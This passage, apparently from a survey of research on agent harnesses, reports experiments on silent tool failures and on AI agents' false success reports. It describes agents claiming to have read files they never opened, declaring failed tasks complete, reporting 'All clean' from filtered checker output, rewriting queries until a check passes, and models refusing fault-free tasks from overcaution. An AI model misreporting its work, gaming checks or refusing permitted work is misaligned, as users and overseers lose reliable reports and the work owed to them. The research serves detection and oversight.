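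The test can pass a wrong count. If the service also counts samples marked "passed provisionally" as passed, it might return 70 and 80, which still add up to 150. The test can also reject a correct count if some samples have no quality record. With ten such samples, a working service may return 60 and 80, which add up to only 140. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that fields with missing values need a three-way version of the test, which they did not use. The simple version held on all 25 queries they tried on live services.

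### Seven models with a faulty catalog

In the main experiment, agents had to count how many of the 400 records in a simulated catalog met two or three conditions. The catalog returned only a number, so an agent could not inspect the records. The experiment used six kinds of fault, such as ignoring the last condition or never reporting more than five matches. Every faulty reply had status 200, and repeating a query gave the same wrong number. Seven open models each did 36 tasks twice under every fault and twice with no fault.

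| What the harness did | Wrong answers under faults | Range across models | Right answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 percent | 32 to 87 percent | 84.9 percent |
| Warned the agent that the count had failed the test | 70.1 percent | 19 to 87 percent | 86.3 percent |
| Warned the agent and allowed it to abstain | 18.2 percent | 0 to 59 percent | 83.5 percent |
| Withheld the count | 1.7 percent | 0 to 4 percent | 84.9 percent |

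The agents noticed the warning. In runs with an earlier version of it, they stated an average confidence of 0.43, compared with 1.00 on tasks without faults, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. But the tasks required a single number in a fixed format, and the agents usually gave one.

Allowing the answer "cannot be determined" in the prompt made a large difference, but only together with the warning. Without the warning, a prompt that urged caution and allowed abstaining left 73.3 percent of answers wrong. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models have learned to guess, and Sethi and colleagues' success with a status line. Developers still face wide variation between models. With the warning and permission to abstain, one model got no answers wrong and another got 59 percent wrong. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues on different grounds that prompts should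 not be the only safeguard in high-stakes work, because other text that reaches the model can manipulate it.

### A judge that advises and a judge that blocks

Withholding might work simply because it takes the decision away from the agent, whatever the quality of the evidence. To test this, Dip and colleagues had a second model judge each count. In some runs the judge saw only the task, the request and the reply. In others it also saw the results of the harness's extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or an order that the harness enforced. These are the shares of wrong answers:

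| What the judge saw | Verdict as advice | Verdict enforced |
|---|---|---|
| The task, request and reply | 71.7 percent | 70.8 percent |
| The same, plus the extra queries | 71.2 percent | 6.1 percent |

Both the extra queries and the enforcement were necessary. Without the queries, enforcement achieved almost nothing, because a wrong count looks like a correct one. With them, the judge flagged 82.4 percent of the faulty runs and 13.9 percent of the fault-free ones. But when the verdict was only advice, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4 percent of flagged runs.

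Agents also gave more wrong answers when they could still see the failed count. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the test but left the failed count in the reply. Wrong answers rose to 8.8 percent, and to 24.8 percent for one model. In about half of these cases, the agent had kept changing its query until one passed the test, then reported that count. A looser query can pass easily but answer a different question. SilentGuard therefore accepts a count only if its query had at least as many conditions as any other in the run.

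Yang and colleagues also found that warnings about results have a limited effect on agents. They labelled false search results as low in reliability and told six models to consider the label. The share of answers that repeated the false content fell only from 75.4 to 70.3 percent.

Agents respond much better to some other kinds of warning. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes software that blocks a tool call if it breaks a rule, such as one about the order of calls, and warns the model. Models repeated the blocked call on their next turn in at most about 4 percent of cases for any kind of rule. An agent loses little by giving up a blocked call, whereas a flagged count is often the only answer it has for the user.

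### GPT-5.6 and a model trained to refuse

Dip and colleagues also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a generation before the current GPT-6. These are the shares of wrong answers under faults:

| What the harness did | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4 percent | 62.3 percent | 59.0 percent |
| Warned the agent | 11.3 percent | 53.9 percent | 63.2 percent |
| Warned the agent and allowed it to abstain | 2.3 percent | 35.9 percent | 45.1 percent |
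| Withheld the count | 0 | 0.2 percent | 1.4 percent |

Sol did worst without help but responded well to a warning, so some models can make the decision themselves. But with warnings on, Sol's score on fault-free tasks fell from 98.6 to 77.8 percent, and the other two models also lost accuracy. The reason is unclear, because the count test raised no false alarms when Dip and colleagues ran it on fault-free tasks without a model. Company policy prevents them from releasing the logs of these runs.

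They also told the three models to run the count test themselves. Wrong answers fell to 4.5 percent on average, but right answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, apparently because the models had become too cautious to answer. When the harness ran the test and withheld failed counts, the models answered 98.1 percent of the fault-free tasks correctly.

Training may offer an option between warning the model and withholding the result. Dip and colleagues trained the small model Phi-4-mini to refuse when the harness reported a failed test. On kinds of fault it had not seen in training, its wrong answers fell from 73.3 to 6.7 percent, and it got every fault-free task right. Training the same model to repair the count instead left 45.3 percent of answers wrong. The trained models still depended on the harness for evidence. When a simulated service gave false but consistent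 counts, the model trained to refuse was wrong every time.

### Warnings that name another tool

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes the best-developed system of warnings. The software analyzes recordings of normal tool use to find properties that always held, called contracts. For example, a price is always positive, or the flight number in a reply always matches the one in the request. If a later result breaks a contract, the agent still receives the result, with a note that names the broken property and lists tools that could supply the value. The agent can ignore the note.

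They tested this on 80 multi-step workflows from Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze, with faults that gave no error message. Across four DeepSeek and Qwen models, the share of completed tasks rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. After 48.6 percent of the notes, the agent next called one of the listed tools. On simulated retail tasks, two DeepSeek models improved by 14 and 12 percentage points.

The list of tools seems to have produced the gain. In a separate test, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning to every result, with or without the list. With the warning alone, agents did about as well as with no warning. Adding the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Warnings that named the exact problem worked no better than general ones, although the test was too small to rule out a modest difference.

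This helps explain why warnings worked so much better here than in the SilentGuard experiment. Many ToolMaze tasks have a second tool that can do the same job, so a warned agent can switch to it. In the faulty catalog, agents rarely found the right count even when the warning suggested another tool. That suggestion cut wrong answers to 37.2 percent, but only 9.8 percent of answers were right, and the rest gave no count.

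Dip and colleagues also ran Outcome Monitors on their faulty catalog, and 72.2 percent of answers were still wrong. That result provides little evidence about warnings, because the software issued a warning in only 3.5 percent of the faulty runs. The wrong counts were positive whole numbers in the right field, so they did not violate any contract.

Panthi and Abdelfattah measured the same weakness with faults based on real incidents, written by someone who had not seen the contracts. The software detected about 46 percent of the faults, and task completion did not improve. It caught none of the eight cases in which a result had been cut short, so it would probably also have missed the incomplete sales table. Even optional warnings can do harm. On tasks without faults, the software made five runs succeed that would otherwise have failed, but it made five others fail, so the total number of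 successes did not change.

### Eleven of fifteen research services

The faulty catalog was a simulation. To see whether real services behave this way, Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public services that researchers use to search for genes, papers, chemicals and other records. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with status 200. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, reported 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225, or 691 times the correct number. Three services ignored a misspelled filter value. Of the 14 services whose page limits could be tested, six returned fewer records per page than requested, without an error. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways.

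The audit shows what happens after a mistake, but it doesn't measure how often agents make one. In a second study, Dip and colleagues made the mistake likely by giving agents documentation for nine of the services with one filter name changed. The seven open models gave wrong answers 89.8 percent of the time. With SilentGuard, wrong answers fell to 21.3 percent and right answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent.

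SilentGuard also checks a request's parameter names against the service's published list and rejects unknown names before sending the request. This check did equally well by itself, so withholding had little to do with that improvement. Like the validator in the SilentProbe study, the check gives the agent an error that lists the permitted options. On services where the filter belongs inside a line of search text, the list doesn't contain the answer, and agents still made many mistakes.

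When the documentation gave the right name but the wrong date format, the name check did not help and only withholding the result did. Withholding reduced wrong answers from 97.1 to 20.0 percent of runs. The answer was right in 2.9 percent of runs, and in the remaining runs the user got no count.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

In the main experiment, right answers under faults fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent when the harness withheld counts after a failed test. Most of the lost answers probably came from one kind of fault, in which the catalog ignored the word "not". The agent's count was right because its query contained no "not", but the harness withheld that count because the test query used the word and failed.

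How much this matters depends on how often services are faulty. Suppose a quarter of 100 counting tasks run into one of the six faults. The averages for the open models imply these results:

| What the harness does | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 | 22 |
| Withholds failed counts | 64 | 2 |
| Tries to repair failed counts | 77 | 3 |

Withholding prevents about 20 wrong answers but also loses four right ones. To find when this is worthwhile, Dip and colleagues give each right answer one point and deduct λ points for each wrong one. For these counting tasks, withholding scores better than doing nothing if λ is above 0.2, meaning a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

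Withholding works less well when the answer is a list of records. It cut wrong lists from 37.8 to 11.5 percent on kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues had not used in designing the system, but it also cut correct lists from 56.7 to 7.1 percent. Withholding is worthwhile here only if λ is above 1.9. A scientist who wants a rough list to start from might reasonably prefer no guard.

A system can always reduce wrong answers by answering less often, so the fair comparison is with one that abstains at random equally often. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that a lightweight monitor based on fixed rules did no better than random abstention. SilentGuard does better, with 3.3 percent of its answers wrong. If an unguarded agent abstained at random until it answered as few tasks as SilentGuard, about a quarter of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

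*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studied a looser form of withholding on simulated retail tasks. After each run, the agent's own model reviewed the last few messages, without access to the database, and accepted or rejected the outcome. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs and 16 of 92 correct ones, for less than one cent per run. Rejecting about five failures for every success is worthwhile where mistakes do serious harm. However, the paper's formula for the value of a review counts a correct result as a success even if the review rejected it, so it understates the harm of withholding.

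For learned contracts, even SilentGuard only warns. It estimates a contract's false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of normal examples in which the contract held, and withholds a result only if that rate is 1 percent or less. No contract in the tests had enough examples to qualify. When Dip and colleagues tried withholding results based on these contracts anyway, agents completed 32.1 percent of tasks, compared with 33.5 percent with warnings. This small difference gives no reason to withhold results on weak evidence.

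### Repairs that make things worse

In the table above, repairing failed counts looks like the best choice. The harness works out the count by another route and releases it if the new count passes its own check. That worked well on the six faults for which Dip and colleagues had designed the repair. They then wrote six new faults and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a model:

| What the harness did | Wrong | Right | No answer |
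|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| Withheld failed counts | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Repaired failed counts | 102 | 79 | 35 |

Withholding left 24.5 percent of the answers wrong, all in cases where the false counts added up and the test passed. Repairing left 47.2 percent wrong, and the harness had marked 49 of the wrong counts as verified, which gives a user less reason to check them than a bare number would. With one fault, in which part of the database did not respond, repairing produced 34 wrong answers in 36 tasks, compared with 20 when the harness did nothing.

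A simpler repair is blind retry, which sends every call twice and keeps the second reply. It works when a fault is brief. On ToolMaze tasks where only the first call to a tool was faulty, agents completed 60.4 percent of tasks with blind retry and 47.6 percent with SilentGuard. On the faulty catalog, where the fault persisted, 74.4 percent of answers were wrong with blind retry, about the same as with no guard.

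Blindly retrying a catalog search is harmless, but some ToolMaze tools book, pay or send messages, and blind retries repeated such actions 2.36 times per run. SilentGuard also resends a call whose result fails a check, and its runs averaged 0.24 repeated actions. Even a retry after a failed check is therefore unsafe for these tools, unless the harness first reads the actual state, as the wrapper from Mansoor and colleagues does. When faults were rare in their simulator, that wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates to zero, from 20 percent on one task and 32 percent on the other.

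### The untested check for writes

Dip and colleagues' experiments on withholding concern reading data, where a failure gives the agent a wrong number. A failed `mkdir` instead gives it a false belief about what it has changed. For such actions they list a check, which is to read back what the agent has just written and compare, but they did not test it. They also examined 84 documented operations from 13 services to see which allow an exact check, and did not count the read-back check for the five operations that write data.

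After `mkdir`, the harness could list the parent folder and refuse to run `mv` if `archive` is missing. This would probably work well on a local disk, where a new folder appears immediately, but less well on a service where changes take time to appear.

Withholding the result of a write does not undo the write, as with the rejected payment reply in the ToolGate example. Zhang and colleagues point out that refunds and cancellations made during a task may also remain in place after the finished task is rejected.

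The closest existing test, by Mansoor and colleagues, used a wrapper that resolved each unclear reply before the model saw it, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do if it learned that a write had failed a check. Nobody has yet compared warning the agent with withholding the result on commands like `mkdir`, where the next step could overwrite or delete something.

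## Whether an agent's final report reveals the failure

If an agent misses a failure while working, the user may still catch it by reading the final report, or a second model may catch it by comparing the report with the record of commands and results. This comparison can reveal, for example, that the agent never opened a file it claims to have read. But if a tool returned success for a command that failed, the record contains the same error as the report, and finding the failure requires checking the actual files or database.

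### Mistaken and contradicted reports

A report is mistaken if it is false but the agent's record gives no sign of it. For example, an agent might read half of a sales table and report revenue of 32,000 dollars, a figure that matches everything it saw. A report is contradicted if the agent's record already shows that it is false, as when an agent receives "Permission denied" from `mkdir` and tells the user that the folder is ready. Neither term implies that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

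Which false reports a study can detect depends on what it compares them with. Comparing a report with the final state of a database detects false reports whether or not the agent's record revealed the failure, but doesn't separate the two kinds. Comparing it with the agent's record detects only claims that the record contradicts or doesn't support.

### Customer-service claims and the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses 9,876 published runs in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The benchmark compares the state of the database at the end of each run with the state the task required. In 1,730 runs, the two states did not match.

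Advani searched the agents' closing messages to customers in those failed runs for two sets of phrases. The first set indicated success, such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled". The second indicated failure or a handoff to a person, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its message contained a phrase from the first set and none from the second. A hand check of 200 runs agreed with the phrase search in 91.5 percent of cases.

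| Tasks | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45 percent | 38 percent | 17 percent |
| Retail | 895 | 47 percent | 28 percent | 24 percent |
| Telecom | 442 | 3 percent | 79 percent | 18 percent |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated user could check the state independently, which may have kept agents from claiming success too early. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because there was only one such domain and it may differ in other ways. The phrase search probably doesn't explain the gap, because even if every unclear telecom run was a false success, the share would be 21 percent.

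False successes made up only 6 percent of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 93 percent of all success claims were true. A customer who reads such a claim therefore has little reason to doubt it, just as an agent has little reason to doubt a `mkdir` that prints nothing.

The database shows that a task failed, but not what the agent had reason to believe. The phrase search could also count an agent that truthfully reports cancelling a ticket that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. So the 45 and 47 percent figures cover mistaken reports, contradicted reports and perhaps some true statements about the wrong action.

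Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps. Some agents recorded their own verdict in a status field, so nobody had to interpret their wording. Of the failures with an explicit verdict, agents had marked 75.8 percent as "success". Those agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are several generations old.

### What the model judges relied on

Advani then asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. He scored the judges by how often they rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. On this scale 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The highest score across all judges and prompts was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. Giving it the expected actions for the task did not help.

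The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with success phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more likely to be complete than runs with an admission of failure, whatever the actual outcome. Part of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. Confident wording can't be the only problem, because the best score was still about 0.61 when judges saw only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results.

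*OSReward* (2026) describes a similar case on a computer desktop. The task required the command `git status`, which never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's narration outweighed that evidence.

### Counting words

Simple classifiers did better than the judges. They count the words and word pairs in a run, give more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, and learn from labelled examples which ones often accompany false success. They scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks absent from their training data. If a company reviewed the tenth of runs that one such classifier ranked most suspicious, it would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best judge's ranking. Half of the classifier's warnings would be false alarms.

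The comparison favours the classifiers, which learned from thousands of labelled runs, while the judges were given no examples. The classifiers also learn how agents tend to talk and act when they wrongly claim success, rather than checking whether anything happened, and those habits depend on the setting. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the score fell to about 0.69 at best. Adding 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new setting raised one version's score to between 0.79 and 0.83, but labelling those examples requires checking the database.

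### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied contradicted reports in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review a folder of files and say how they had scoped the review. The five tasks were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a review of mathematical proofs and a review of a team's work backlog. The folders held between 100 and 519 files, and each task's files fit within every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files.

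The twelve models included Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models. Each proprietary model ran in its developer's own harness. Most models did every task 20 times, for 1,140 runs in all.

A file counted as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool's output. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of unopened files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could measure what the agents missed:

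| Files opened and what the agent reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1 percent | 32.4 percent |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13.3 percent | 76.8 percent |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 18.7 percent | 42.0 percent |
| Left files unopened and claimed to have read everything | 35.9 percent | 58.2 percent |

The reports in the last two rows are misleading. Claude Opus 5 gave such reports in 59 percent of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 96 percent, the highest. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

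Some of these agents may have believed their reports. An agent can run one command to print every file but receive only the first part of the output. If it then reports that it read every file in full, it has made the same mistake as an agent that assumes `mkdir` worked. The agent's record still contradicts the report, because the missing text never appeared there.

Delegation makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. If a second agent falsely claims to have read its share and the main agent passes the claim on, the main agent's report may be only mistaken. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation. When it was required, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81 to 94 percent. Misleading reports still fell from about 46 to 31 percent of all runs,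 because more reviews were complete.

The tasks were deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. But they suggest that training against false claims has not been enough to prevent them. OpenAI had trained an earlier model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs.

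### Failures visible in the last picture

*RUIBench* (2026) tested newer models on simulated robot tasks such as sorting shapes. When a task failed, Claude Opus 5.5 still declared it complete 82 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 71 percent. A fresh model that saw only the final camera pictures sent to the agent recognised the failure in 70 percent of Claude's false claims and 81 percent of GPT-6 Astra's, so most of those claims contradicted evidence the agents already had.

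The fresh judge for GPT-6 Astra was the same model, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain those failures. GPT-6 Astra made 92 percent of its false claims without looking again, and Claude made 70 percent of its false claims that way.

### Comparing each claim with the record

A judge does better if it checks the report claim by claim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions with software developers and found that 37.2 percent contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. In one session, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line stating that 236 files had been checked, then reported "All clean." The file count showed only that the checker had run, and could appear alongside errors.

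Yang and colleagues then used GPT-6 Astra to find such claims. It found 60 percent of them when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, and 87 percent when told to extract each claim, compare it with the record and cite the evidence. With the detailed instructions, 91 percent of its warnings were correct. This is much better than Advani's judges did, but the task was easier because the model only had to decide whether the record supported a claim. The researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the model, which would inflate its score.

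A judge with the full record can still miss a false report if it never compares the two. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in simulated customer-service runs and tested a small Qwen model as the judge. When told to check every step, it caught all 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. But when the fault was an invented promise added to the reply, it caught one wording in all eight attempts and the other three in only one of 42 attempts combined. The judge discussed the reply in 39 of its 41 misses, and in 11 it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it.

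### Judges that can look for themselves

Even a perfect comparison with the record will not catch a mistaken report. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) gives a small example. An agent repeatedly changed a piece of work whose real effect only a hidden simulation of users could measure. The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times, but 56 percent of the changes brought none. A judge that read the work and every change still accepted many changes that made things worse. On a second task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge wrongly accepted none.

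Judges assess an agent's work more accurately when they have tools. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restored the files, databases or documents that an agent had left behind and let the judge inspect them. For other tasks, the judge could search the web. With tools, GPT-5 mini's score on a measure that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms rose from 59 to 72 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 64 to 77. Both still made many errors, because a judge with tools also has to decide where to look.

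Ordinary code judges whether a task succeeded more accurately than a model does when someone can specify what success looks like. On 120 computer tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), code that read the application's state agreed with human graders 113 times, while a model judge agreed with them 95 times. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that benchmark checks often have access that deployed software may lack. For example, a shop can query its own orders, but a customer's agent may see only what the shop's website returns.

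According to the same paper, a judge helps most when it has evidence that the agent did not use. This is consistent with the SilentGuard experiment, in which a model judge became useful only after it was given the harness's extra queries.

### What a useful report contains

Users have to do extra work when they find these errors themselves. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. They recommend that agents specify the exact file or version a report concerns, the conditions of any check, the evidence, and whatever remains unchecked.

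For the spreadsheet job, an agent might normally write "I created the archive folder and moved your spreadsheets into it." This describes the commands it issued, and it would read the same if the folder were in the wrong place. A more useful report would describe the state after the last command:

```
Observed after the move:
  /home/ana/archive exists and is a folder
  12 of 12 .csv files are in it, with the same hashes as before
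  0 .csv files remain in /home/ana/reports
Not checked:
  whether other programs still look for the files in the old folder
```

The harness should fill in the report's observed lines from its own check, because a model can invent a folder listing as easily as test results. The agent can add what it did and why. If the harness finds only 9 of the 12 files, the report should name the missing three and keep the correct statement about the other nine. An agent that replies only that it cannot confirm the move avoids a false claim but leaves the user to find out which files are safe.
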